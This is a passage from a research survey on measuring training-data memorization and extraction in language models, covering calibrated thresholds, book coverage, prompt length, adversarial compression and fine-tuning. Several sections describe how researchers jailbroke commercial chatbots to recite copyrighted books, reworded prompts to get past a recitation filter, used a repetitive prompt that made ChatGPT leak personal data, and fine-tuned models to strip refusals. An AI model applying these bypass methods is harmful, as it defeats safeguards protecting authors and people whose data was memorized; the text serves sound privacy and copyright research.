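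The choice of threshold reverses the comparison between short and long suffixes. Cooper and colleagues scored the OLMo passages by probability and allowed a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For 10-token suffixes, the controls required a threshold of 0.95, so a passage counted only if the model was almost certain to produce it. For 50-token suffixes, the threshold was about 0.000009. What they call the calibrated memorization rate is the share of training passages above the threshold minus the false-positive rate. It was 1.06% for 10 tokens and 2.64% for 50. The shorter suffixes had ten times the raw greedy rate but less than half the calibrated rate, because the scores of unseen text fall much faster with length than those of memorized text.

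The calibrated rate also depends on which false-positive rate the researcher accepts. When Cooper and colleagues sampled from the whole vocabulary and used 50-token suffixes, OLMo 2 32B had a calibrated rate of 3.70% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 11.38% at 1% and 23.22% at 10%. The difference between models can change too. The 13B and 32B models had practically the same calibrated rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but the 32B model's was clearly higher at 1%. Researchers therefore need to report the false-positive rate with a calibrated rate, as well as the temperature with a sampled rate.

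### What the guarantee rests on

The false-positive rate is correct only if the model did not see the controls in training and if test passages it did not see would tend to score like the controls. Failures of these two conditions can bias the rate in opposite directions.

If the controls are harder to predict than the passages under test, their scores are too low, which makes the threshold too low and lets more guesses pass than the stated rate allows. This could be a mild problem for the Wikipedia experiment, because entries from 2024 may more often concern recent events, which would be hard to predict for a model whose training data ends in 2023. Cooper and colleagues accept that some mismatch can remain however carefully researchers pick the controls. Some texts have no close controls. For example, Arthur Conan Doyle wrote no Sherlock Holmes stories after the training cutoff, so a researcher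 testing his stories has to use other mysteries or general prose as controls and say so.

Contaminated controls, which contain text from the training data, have the opposite effect. For example, a new Wikipedia entry may reuse an old paragraph that the model memorized. If the model reproduces that paragraph, the control gets a high score, which raises the threshold and hides real memorization.

A few such controls can greatly lower the calibrated rate. Cooper and colleagues found 12 among their 5,000 Wikipedia controls (0.24%). At the strictest setting, where the threshold is the highest control score, removing them raised the calibrated rate from 0.44% to 3.06%. With them included, the test missed about six-sevenths of the memorization it could otherwise detect.

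Cleaning the controls can bias the test toward finding memorization. A researcher who inspects only the highest-scoring controls can only lower the threshold, which always produces more claims of memorization. Cooper and colleagues limited this risk by removing only passages whose older source they could verify. Anyone who relies on such a test should ask which controls the researcher removed and on what evidence.

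The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of controls. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the actual false-positive rate would be between about 0.03% and 0.2% for 95% of those sets. The guarantee applies to only one passage at a time, so if someone tests 10,000 unseen passages at 1%, about 100 will pass. These false positives matter more for a list of passages the model supposedly trained on than for an overall rate, where one can subtract the expected number. Cooper and colleagues describe standard corrections for such lists but don't apply them, because their claims concern one passage at a time. One of the corrections would need about five million controls to keep the chance of any false claim among 5,000 passages at 0.1%.

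### Coverage of a whole document

A rate over sampled passages doesn't tell us how much of a particular book a model has memorized. For that, researchers use coverage, the share of the document that lies inside at least one passage counted as a match:

coverage = characters inside at least one matching passage / all characters in the document

The passages overlap heavily because the researcher slides a window through the text and tests a new passage every few characters or words. Coverage counts each character only once. If the matching passages in a 1,000-character document cover characters 1–200 and 101–300, the coverage is 30%, not 40%.

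The researcher prompts the model with the true text preceding each passage, so an error in one passage doesn't carry over into the next. High coverage therefore doesn't mean the model will write out the book from beginning to end.

Cooper and colleagues measured coverage for *The Da Vinci Code* and three other books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B. For each, they used a newer book by the same author as the control. They first had to remove quotations of older works from the control books. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for instance, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had very probably memorized. They then set the threshold by rounding the probability of the highest-scoring control passage up to the next power of ten.

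| Book in the training data | Control book | Threshold | Coverage above the threshold | Coverage above 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Effectively none | Effectively none |

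These figures come from a matched comparison, but the conformal test's guarantee doesn't apply to them. It requires controls that are interchangeable with the passage under test, and overlapping windows from a single book are not. The threshold is the highest score that one newer book happened to reach, and it varies by a factor of a million across the four pairs. So we can't calculate an error rate for the 68.5% figure for *The Da Vinci Code*. Still, raising the threshold by a factor of 100,000 only lowers the coverage to 55.6%, so the conclusion that the model memorized more than half the book doesn't depend much on the exact threshold.

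*Killer Instinct* is a useful check on the method. It was in the training data like the others, but only one of its passages scored above the threshold. If the method flagged passages indiscriminately, many more of them would have scored that high.

### Extractable memorization, redefined

Some memorized passages are far too improbable for sampling ever to produce them. To exclude these, Cooper and colleagues revised the definition of extractable memorization. One first fixes an extraction procedure, a query budget n and a tolerance δ. A text is then extractably memorized if it meets two conditions:

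- Its score is above the threshold from a matched comparison.
- The procedure produces it within n queries with a probability of at least 1 − δ, either by sampling or by another decoding method of similar cost.

Text that the model copies from the prompt fails the first condition, because text it never saw in training scores just as high. A passage from *The Da Vinci Code* with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ meets the first condition but fails the second.

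For *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues set the budget at 100,000 queries and the tolerance at 5%. By the formula for repeated attempts, a passage then needs a probability of at least about 0.003%. Such passages cover 12.3% of the book if matches must be exact, and at least 18.7% if they may differ by five tokens. These figures are much less sensitive to the choice of control book than the 68.5%, because 0.003% is more than 10¹⁶ times the highest score in the control.

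The clause about other decoding methods makes a small difference here. A beam search that takes about as much computation as 20 samples exactly recovered passages covering 10.4% of the book. Its output included passages covering 1.8% of the book that random sampling would probably not have produced within 100,000 attempts.

Cooper and colleagues give 100,000 queries as an example of a realistic budget. This budget applies to each passage separately, and each passage needs its own prompt, taken from the book. That is generous for an ordinary chatbot user, who may not own the book and won't send the same prompt 100,000 times, but it could be modest for someone running a downloaded model on their own hardware.

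### Can models complete text they never trained on?

Some researchers question how much a verbatim completion proves. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 25. It did for 151,598 sequences. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them.

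To find out why, Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a random selection of the surviving sequences. They found near copies of every one, with small differences that had let the copies escape deletion. When they deleted more aggressively, removing any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target, the share of sequences the new model could complete fell to about 1%. Most of the remaining sequences were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had creatively reinvented a text.

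Near copies are especially likely for the kind of text that models memorize. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment's design with a smaller OLMo 2 model, found that many of the memorized sequences were software licences and other boilerplate. The web has many slightly different copies of a standard licence, so deleting one exact wording leaves the others in place.

Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this. They fine-tuned existing models on recent texts, including a newspaper article and a blog post, that had been scrambled so that they shared no long run of tokens with the originals. Even a model with half a billion parameters could learn to complete one of the texts word for word from versions with about half the tokens replaced at random. A developer who searches the training data for shared runs of words could therefore report no overlap with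 a text the model had effectively trained on.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue that producing a text doesn't prove memorization, since a model can answer an addition problem it has never seen. To separate memorization from general ability, they trained small models on deduplicated datasets of different sizes, made up of 64-token sequences from web pages. They then measured greedy extraction on the training sequences and on 10,000 unseen ones. With a 32-token prefix and a very small training set, they could extract every training sequence. As the training set grew, the extraction rate fell until it was almost the same as the rate for the unseen sequences. They conclude that, for a large enough dataset without duplicates, generalization explains all successful extraction.

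Cooper and colleagues reply that neither group removed near-duplicates of training text from the sequences it treated as unseen. If a model trained on a slightly different copy of a passage, its completion of the passage may well reflect memorization. They also argue that a negative result from one extraction procedure doesn't refute a calibrated claim based on another.

The reply explains most of the 40% in the deletion experiment, and Liu and colleagues' own searches support it. But it is a little unfair to them, because their five-token filter did remove many near-duplicates, which is probably why the share fell so far. They also report that completion and presence in the training data mostly go together, and they attribute the exceptions to definitions that count shared runs of words. The two groups mostly agree about the facts, and Liu and colleagues' main conclusion is not that extraction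 is unreliable.

Liu and colleagues establish that you can't tell from a completion which copy of a text the model learned from. If a model completes a widely quoted speech, the developer trained it on the speech in some form, but not necessarily on the version a particular website published.

The near-duplicate reply is weaker against Morris and colleagues, who used an already deduplicated dataset and then removed the further 1–2% of sequences that became duplicates once cut to 64 tokens. Some near-duplicates may have survived, but Cooper and colleagues don't show that there were enough to explain the result.

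Morris and colleagues in effect ran a matched comparison. They scored training text and comparable unseen text in the same way and found no difference, so there was no basis for claiming memorization. Cooper and colleagues' method would have led to the same conclusion. That conclusion doesn't carry over to cases where the rates for training and unseen text differ widely, such as the 50-token Wikipedia suffixes or *The Da Vinci Code*. Real training corpora also contain many copies of popular texts, and Morris and colleagues deliberately excluded such duplicates.

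Their own data also show that a model can retain information about its training text without reproducing it. In some of their experiments, the extraction rate was zero, but a simple test based on how well the model predicted each sequence could tell training sequences from unseen ones with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

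## Prompting: from training-text prefixes to adversarial prompts

Most of the rates so far come from one kind of prompt, the 50 tokens that precede a passage in the training data. Hardly anyone outside a laboratory prompts a model this way. Most people ask for an essay or an explanation. Someone who wants a chatbot to reproduce a book will probably just ask for it, and may try to get around a refusal. Extraction rates obtained with these different kinds of prompt measure different things.

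| Prompt | What it gives the model | Question its rate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | A task, with no training text | How much existing text do people receive without asking for it? |
| Natural prefix | The 50 or so tokens before the target | Does the model continue this passage from its opening? |
| Longer prefix | Hundreds of tokens before the target | How much can an auditor find who already has the text? |
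| Request to continue a work | An instruction and an opening line | Can a user get the work by asking for it? |
| Adversarial prompt | Whatever wording a search turns up | Can a determined person get the text despite refusals? |

How much training text a prompt contains is separate from how adversarial it is. An 800-token prefix gives the model a long passage from a book without being adversarial, while an adversarial prompt may contain no training text.

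### Ordinary requests

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) measured how much existing text models reproduce when answering everyday prompts. They gave GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models 3,696 prompts for 15 tasks, such as writing a travel blog post. They then searched the answers for strings of at least 50 characters that appear word for word in ten terabytes of web text. These strings made up between about 7% and just over 15% of the output, depending on the model.

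These percentages are shares of what the model writes, whereas most extraction rates are shares of the training passages tested, so the two aren't comparable. Fifty characters is also only roughly 13 to 17 tokens, and many strings of that length are stock phrases. To see how much memorization contributed, the researchers asked the models for news articles about events from before and after their training data ended. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which suggests that about half of that overlap would have occurred without any memory of the event.

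People also reuse phrases, but less often. When Aerni and colleagues collected human answers to similar tasks, the median share of text in matching strings was zero for humans and as high as 7.5% for some models. Film reviews were an exception, where the human average was over 7% because some reviewers had plagiarised.

The rate depends heavily on what people ask for. Explanatory writing produced three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing, and requests for encyclopedia entries averaged over 27% overlap. Only about 2.5% of answers contained a match of 100 characters or more, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000 or more. The longest match came from a request for a tutorial on setting up a web server. Asking the model to be creative lowered the average overlap but didn't prevent occasional long matches. Changing the temperature made almost no difference, although it matters a great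 deal in tests that target one particular passage.

### Longer prefixes

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) is the standard reference on prefix length. It tested whether GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, would produce the next 50 tokens of a training sequence under greedy decoding. The model did so for 33% of sequences with a 50-token prompt and 65% with a 450-token prompt. The paper uses the term "discoverability phenomenon" for the finding that some memorization becomes visible only under the right conditions, such as a long enough prompt.

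Both figures are far higher than the rates in earlier sections because Carlini and colleagues oversampled repeated text. They picked equal numbers of sequences from each band of repetition counts, from a few copies to several hundred. They estimated that GPT-J had memorized at least 1% of the Pile as a whole. They also drew a separate sample for each length. A 500-token text that occurs hundreds of times, such as a software licence, may well be a different kind of text from a 100-token one, so some of the increase may come from differences between the texts rather than from longer prefixes.

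Later work removed this problem by keeping the text fixed. In their 2025 study of books, Cooper and colleagues tested the same passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* on Llama 3.1 70B with prefixes of different lengths. Coverage (the share of the book inside at least one extracted passage) rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. For a novel published after the model's training data ended, coverage stayed at zero for every prefix length, apart from the copyright notice, so the longer prefixes did not simply make the text easier to guess.

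A small rise in average token probability can produce an increase this large. If the tokens of a 50-token passage have an average (geometric mean) probability of 0.80, the whole passage has a probability of about 0.0014%, far below the usual 0.1% threshold. If a longer prefix raises the average to 0.88, the passage's probability rises to about 0.17%, and it counts as extracted.

Longer prefixes also make results more stable. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* compares prefixes of 32, 64 and 128 tokens and finds that the set of extractable passages depends less on the surrounding context as the prefix grows. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) finds that longer prompts reveal many more memorized 50-token suffixes but help less with four-token names such as "United States of America", which a model will often produce without a specific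 prompt.

How realistic a long prefix is depends on who is prompting the model. Someone trying to steal a private document usually doesn't have the 450 tokens that come before the part they want, and Carlini and colleagues note that this makes attacks harder. The need for long prefixes also complicates audits, because a developer who tests only short prompts will miss much of what the model has memorized.

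### Whole books in open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues set out in 2025 to measure how much of a particular book a model has memorized. They used the sliding window described earlier and moved it ten characters at a time, so *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping passages. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training.

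The results varied widely between books and between models. The table shows how much of each of two books is covered by passages with at least a 1% chance of appearing per attempt. All three models had Books3 in their training data.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

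An average over random passages hides this variation. Cooper and colleagues estimated the average extraction rate of Llama 3.1 70B on Books3 at about 0.6%, yet the same model had memorized essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. Most of the 200 books seemed closer to *Sandman Slim*, which was memorized much less. The researchers picked half of the books by hand, including popular titles and works by authors suing Meta, so the share of heavily memorized books in this sample isn't an estimate for Books3 as a whole.

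Size explains only some of the differences between models. Llama 3.1 70B had a coverage of about 49% for *The Alchemist*, compared with 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B, two models of similar size. It isn't known whether Qwen and DeepSeek were trained on Books3, so they may have seen fewer copies of the book. But newer Llama models also tended to memorize more than older ones of similar size, even though Meta trained all of them on Books3.

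The sliding window gives the model the true text before every passage, so anyone who wanted to obtain a book this way would already need at least half of it. Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, started with only the first few words when it produced its near-exact copy of *Harry Potter*. It wrote a short stretch at a time, and its own recent output became the prompt for the next stretch. Once it had reproduced the first pages correctly, those pages worked as a long prefix, which probably explains why such a short opening was enough. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the researchers inserted the next chapter heading when it did. They present the result as an extreme case that most of the books they tested wouldn't match.

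### A chat model that looked safe

Prefix tests rely on the model continuing whatever text it receives, but a chatbot has learned to reply. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the output of gpt-3.5-turbo, then a ChatGPT model, consisted of 50-token strings found in nine terabytes of web text. When the model was prompted with short random snippets, a standard attack on base models, the share was 0.02%. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model without the chat format, it was 0.85%. A tester who had stopped there might have wrongly concluded that chat training had nearly solved the problem.

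They then found an unusual, repetitive prompt that made the chat model drop its conversational style and produce text resembling web pages. Memorized text appeared about 150 times as often. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different training examples, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of 15,000 outputs checked, 16.9% contained memorized personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

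Nasr and colleagues then used the recovered text to measure how much a prefix test would miss. They took the 1,000 longest strings, prompted the chat model with all but the last 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced those 50. It reproduced them exactly for 3.5% of the strings and with small errors for another 4%. The instruct model completed 75% exactly. The prefix test therefore missed more than 90% of the strings, all of which the chat model had already reproduced.

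Researchers can rarely calculate a miss rate like this. All 1,000 strings came from text that one attack recovered, so the miss rate for all memorized text could be different. The result is still strong evidence that a low prefix-based extraction rate for a chat model is a poor measure of what the model has memorized.

The choice of prompt also matters for base models. Nasr and colleagues compared the prefix test with random prompting on GPT-J, using a set of sequences from earlier work. The prefix test found 5,010 memorized sequences. Random prompting found only 1,799 of these, even after several hundred billion tokens of output, but it found 618 that the prefix test had missed. The prefix test is therefore not a strict upper bound on what an attacker could extract, though researchers often treat it as an upper bound. Nasr and colleagues suspect that greedy decoding caused these misses.

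The attack worked on no other production model the researchers tried, and they gave OpenAI 90 days to address it before publishing. It recovered whatever text the model happened to emit, so it did not show whether someone could extract a particular book from a commercial product.

### Asking production models for a book

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried this with four commercial models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They chose 13 books, most of which Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, and worked in two phases.

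1. They gave the model the start of the book's opening, usually a sentence or two, with an instruction to continue it word for word. The phase succeeded if one unbroken verbatim match covered at least 60% of the rest of the opening.
2. They then asked the model again and again to continue, without supplying any more of the book. They stopped when it refused, signalled the end of the book or used up the query budget. Some runs also ended with a server error.

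Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a jailbreak, an adversarial prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. Their simple automated method tried random variations of the instruction until one worked, up to 10,000 attempts.

They scored the output by what they call near-verbatim recall, the share of the book's words that the output reproduces in long, nearly exact passages. A program finds the stretches of text that match the book, joins neighbouring stretches separated by only a few words, and then discards any passage with fewer than 100 matching words. For example, two matching 70-word stretches separated by a three-word error count as 140 words, but a 70-word stretch on its own is discarded.

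The 100-word minimum is strict because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what these models trained on, so the match itself has to show that the book was in the training data. The score can therefore miss real extraction, such as passages that the model reproduces in the wrong order. It also does not count imitation, so GPT-4.1's recall for *A Game of Thrones* was zero even though it wrote scenes that closely followed the book's plot and used its characters' names.

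These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

This book is not typical, since most of the experiments recovered 10% or less of a book, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. A low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% extracted from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words. As a negative control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and every model failed the first phase.

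Ahmed and colleagues explicitly refuse to rank the models in the table. They adjusted the generation settings separately for each model to extract as much text as possible, and mostly report the best single run. They used a jailbreak on only two of the models, and using it on the other two might have changed their results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they tried nine combinations of settings on this book, and recall varied widely between them.

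GPT-4.1 scored low mainly because it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, which kept the main procedure from reaching the rest of the book. The researchers recovered more text when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals. This variant also gave the model the first sentence of every chapter, so its results aren't comparable with those of the main procedure.

The number of jailbreak attempts is a noisy measure too. If every attempt has the same chance of success, a first success on attempt 258 is compatible with an average of anywhere from about 70 to 10,000 attempts (a 95% interval). For a first success on attempt 5,179, the range is about 1,400 to 200,000. These ranges overlap, so we can't conclude from this one book that GPT-4.1 is harder to jailbreak. The other books provide better evidence, since GPT-4.1 almost always needed far more attempts, often 10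 to 1,000 times as many. But that comparison holds only for this jailbreak and this instruction.

Even a run without a jailbreak differs from ordinary use. Gemini 2.5 Pro at first stopped returning text because of a filter against reciting copyrighted material, and the researchers changed the settings and the wording of their prompts to avoid it. This may help explain an apparent conflict with a fine-tuning study. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro refuses to produce long verbatim excerpts when asked directly. A model may refuse a direct request for an excerpt but continue the text when given its opening.

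Ahmed and colleagues ran the experiments in August and September 2025. When they checked again that December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The developers have since released newer models, and the 2025 figures are a poor guide to those because the training data and safeguards may have changed.

### Prompts that contain the answer

A more elaborate prompt is also more likely to reveal the text it is meant to extract, a problem called prompt leakage. The clearest case is the "repeat after me" test described earlier, in which OLMo 2 32B copied unseen passages about as often as training passages.

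If a definition counts a text as extractable whenever some prompt makes the model produce it, it will also count texts that the prompt itself leaks. A capable model will repeat almost any short text it is given, so nearly everything would qualify. Early work on extraction therefore disallowed prompts that contain the target. But a prompt can still leak part of a text, for example by including its rarest words, and a natural prefix can do so by accident, as when the target is the second chorus of a song and the prefix includes the first.

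Aerni and colleagues handled accidental leakage by subtracting from each match any text it shared with the prompt. The matched comparison described earlier is a more general remedy. Cooper and colleagues argue that it makes a ban on leaky prompts unnecessary, because leakage also raises the controls' scores. This argument holds only if the prompts leak equally in both groups. If a tester writes detailed prompts for the suspected training text and vague ones for the controls, leakage will look like memorization.

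### Adversarial compression

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed a different solution, which is to limit the length of the prompt. If a prompt is shorter than the text it produces, they argue, the rest of the text must have come from the weights. They define the adversarial compression ratio as

ratio = tokens in the target / tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

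where the model uses greedy decoding and has to reproduce the target exactly. A text counts as memorized if the ratio is above 1. For example, a four-token prompt that produces a 12-token line from *Hamlet* has a ratio of 3. An automated search looks for the shortest prompt, which often reads as gibberish. The search can miss shorter prompts, so the measured ratio is a lower bound.

A test that uses optimized prompts is harder to evade than a prefix test. A developer can stop a chatbot from completing famous quotations by telling it not to give them. Schwarzschild and colleagues gave a Llama 2 chat model this instruction and found that a short optimized prompt still produced a quotation.

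In a check for false positives on Pythia models, the search never found a prompt shorter than the text itself for any of 100 random token strings, or for sentences from news articles published after training. Pythia 1.4B had, however, memorized almost half of a set of famous quotations by this measure.

The random strings are a weaker check than they seem, because counting alone nearly guarantees the result. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ possible strings of n tokens but fewer than Vⁿ/(V − 1) shorter prompts. Greedy decoding gives one output per prompt, so shorter prompts can produce fewer than one in V − 1 of the n-token strings. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a sample of 100 random strings would almost certainly contain none that a shorter prompt could produce, whatever the model had memorized. The news sentences are a better test because ordinary sentences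 are a tiny fraction of all possible strings, so the counting argument doesn't rule out a short prompt for each of them.

Cooper and colleagues later found a 22-token prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce a 23-token sentence it can't have memorized. The model dates from 2023, and the sentence is a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals. The ratio of target length to prompt length was 1.05, compared with 1.21 for a well-known quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, which Schwarzschild and colleagues had used as an example of memorized text. The prompt for Brunson's remark contained several of the remark's own words, so the length limit had not prevented leakage.

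This isn't quite a counterexample to the original definition, because Cooper and colleagues relaxed the rule for success. In 11 of their 16 runs, the published code accepted prompts that then failed to reproduce the target, so they required only that the geometric mean probability of the target's tokens be at least 0.9. Over 23 tokens, this guarantees a probability of only about 9% for the whole remark, whereas the original definition requires greedy decoding to produce it every time.

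The result also comes from a single sentence that passed by one token, so it can't be used to estimate how often unseen text would pass. But it shows that a ratio just above 1 is weak evidence under the relaxed rule. A ratio of 3 is much harder to explain by leakage, although the four-token prompt for the *Hamlet* line also contained some of the line's opening words. A tester could set the cut-off by running the search on many comparable unseen sentences, as in the matched comparisons described earlier, but the search takes a lot of compute and would have to run separately for each sentence.

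The same doubt applies to the method's most interesting use, checking whether unlearning has worked. Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget particular text. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on questions and answers about invented authors, then trained it to forget some of them. After 16 steps, it could no longer complete any of those answers exactly, but short prompts still produced a considerable share of them. They conclude that the text was still in the weights. This is plausible, since the model had trained on the answers and had lost them only a few steps earlier. Running the same search on similar answers that the model had never seen would help confirm it.

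## Fine-tuning a model to bring out memorized text

Unlike the methods described so far, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. It can make a chatbot produce memorized text that it won't produce when asked, even if the fine-tuning data contains none of that text.

Fine-tuning can bring out memorized text because a model memorizes books during pre-training, while its refusals and conversational habits mostly come from post-training, which may leave the memorized text in place. Suppose a chatbot refuses to continue a passage 9,999 times in 10,000, but completes it half the time when it doesn't refuse. Its chance of producing the passage is 0.005% per attempt. If fine-tuning removes the refusals, the chance rises ten-thousandfold to 50%, although the model has learned nothing new about the passage.

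Chat models also tend to paraphrase. In an example from *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, GPT-4o received a summary of a passage from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *Between the World and Me* and restated the summary in ornate prose. After fine-tuning, it responded to the same summary with long stretches of the book.

Nasr and colleagues had already used fine-tuning to extract training data from ChatGPT. A later version of their work, published in 2025 at the machine learning conference ICLR, describes two attacks that undo a model's chat training: the repetitive prompt from the previous section and a fine-tuning attack. They used these attacks to recover thousands of training examples.

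Fine-tuning doesn't remove safeguards outside the model. Google's recitation filter still blocked some outputs of a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which returned an empty response and the name of the book it would have recited. Gemini's low scores on some books may therefore be due to the filter rather than to a lack of memorization.

### Was the text revealed, taught or supplied?

A fine-tuned model may produce a passage from a book because it memorized the passage in pre-training, but there are other possible explanations. The fine-tuning data may have contained the passage, so that the researchers themselves taught it to the model. The prompt may have supplied much of the wording. Or fine-tuning may have made the model better at imitating novels, so that it produces short phrases from a book more often without having memorized the book.

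Researchers can make sure that fine-tuning didn't teach the model the book's text by keeping the book out of the fine-tuning data. This is harder if they fine-tune on the same author's other books, since authors reuse passages and publishers reprint essays in later collections. Fine-tuning on a different author is safer. Even with these precautions, matches could still come from wording in the prompt or from better imitation. Testing for these requires a comparison with books the model has never seen.

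### Training models to expand plot summaries

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to turn plot summaries into prose. The researchers divided books into excerpts and had GPT-4o summarise each one in about half as many words, keeping the characters' names and the order of events. They trained the models on pairs of summaries and excerpts, then tested them on summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

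They tested 81 books. For 30 of them, they fine-tuned the models on other works by the same author. For the other 51, by 32 authors, they fine-tuned the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami. They sampled 100 outputs for each excerpt, or about 7.3 million across the three models.

The main measure is the share of a book's words that lie in a match of at least five consecutive words with any of the outputs. A match can come from anywhere in the book. Before counting, the researchers remove any stretch of five or more words that also appears in the prompt. This is a form of coverage, but its minimum length is far shorter than the 50-token passages used for the coverage figures in earlier sections.

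GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.36% before fine-tuning. (The researchers didn't run this baseline in full for the other two models because of the cost.) After fine-tuning, coverage averaged 35.24% across the three models for the same-author books and 48.54% for the others.

Average coverage was higher after fine-tuning on Murakami's novels than after fine-tuning on an author's own books, but the two averages come from different test books, and the books tested with Murakami include many bestsellers. When the researchers replaced Murakami with randomly chosen authors for five of the test authors, coverage changed by only about 3% on average. The test book therefore seems to matter much more than the fine-tuning author.

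The revised paper also compares three stages of one model, Llama 3.1 405B. Coverage was 92.0% for the base model, between 10.5% and 24.5% for the instruction-tuned model, and between 49.7% and 80.3% after fine-tuning. We would expect this pattern if post-training had hidden the text and fine-tuning had brought part of it back. It's hard to explain the pattern as fine-tuning teaching the model the text, since the base model scored higher without fine-tuning.

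### High coverage without long passages

The researchers also report the longest stretch of the book that a model reproduced in a single output. The two measures can give very different impressions of the same book.

| Book | Fine-tuned model | Coverage | Longest match in one output | Longest block after merging outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Hunger Games* | GPT-4o | 79.2% | 467 words | 3,761 words |
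| *Slouching Towards Bethlehem* | DeepSeek V3.1 | 32.8% | 406 words | 627 words |
| *The Client* | GPT-4o | 47.2% | 20 words | 66 words |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | GPT-4o | 43.0% | 17 words | 53 words |

The evidence of memorization is much stronger for *Slouching Towards Bethlehem* than for *The Client*, even though *The Client* has higher coverage. Nobody produces 406 consecutive words of a Joan Didion essay by chance. The merged blocks in the last column combine matches from many outputs, so they aren't passages that any model wrote. Some may consist entirely of short fragments that happen to overlap or touch.

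After fine-tuning, at least one of the three models reproduced 37 or more consecutive words in a single output for 70 of the 81 books. 37 words is roughly the 50-token length used in most extraction research. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words.

### Five words are easy to match

In July 2026, Cooper and colleagues cited the paper among studies that overstate extraction because their matches are too short or their prompts leak the text. In September, Cooper published a detailed critique arguing that the paper's coverage figures rest on an invalid measurement procedure.

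Cooper's main objection is to the five-word minimum. Five words are about seven tokens. If a model that has never seen a book gives each token a probability of 50%, it has a 0.8% chance of producing all seven in one attempt and about a 54% chance of producing them at least once in 100 attempts. With the same probability per token, the chance of matching a 50-token passage at least once in 100 attempts is less than one in ten trillion.

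Pooling the outputs makes this worse, because extra outputs can raise coverage but never lower it. In 24 of the 243 book-model combinations, Cooper found coverage between 20% and 51% even though no single output matched more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt. The books involved include *The Client* and *The Love Hypothesis*. In these cases, the results don't establish that the model memorized anything.

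Cooper also complained that the paper didn't give the distribution of match lengths. The current version does, and the distribution largely supports the objection. In the experiments with Murakami, 76.6% of coverage came from matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% came from matches of 50 words or more. Short matches therefore account for about 37 percentage points of the 48.54% average coverage, and the longest matches for fewer than three.

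Three per cent of a 100,000-word novel is still 3,000 words, and the long matches are concentrated in certain books. But 3% is far below the "up to 85-90%" in the paper's abstract, which refers to the books with the highest coverage.

### Estimating the chance matches

The revised paper estimates how much coverage arises by chance. The researchers compared each of the 30 books from the same-author experiments with the outputs that the fine-tuned models had generated for three unrelated books. The average coverage was 11.10%. When they compared the books with one another, average coverage was 0.90%, presumably because a single book offers far fewer chances for a match than 100 outputs per excerpt.

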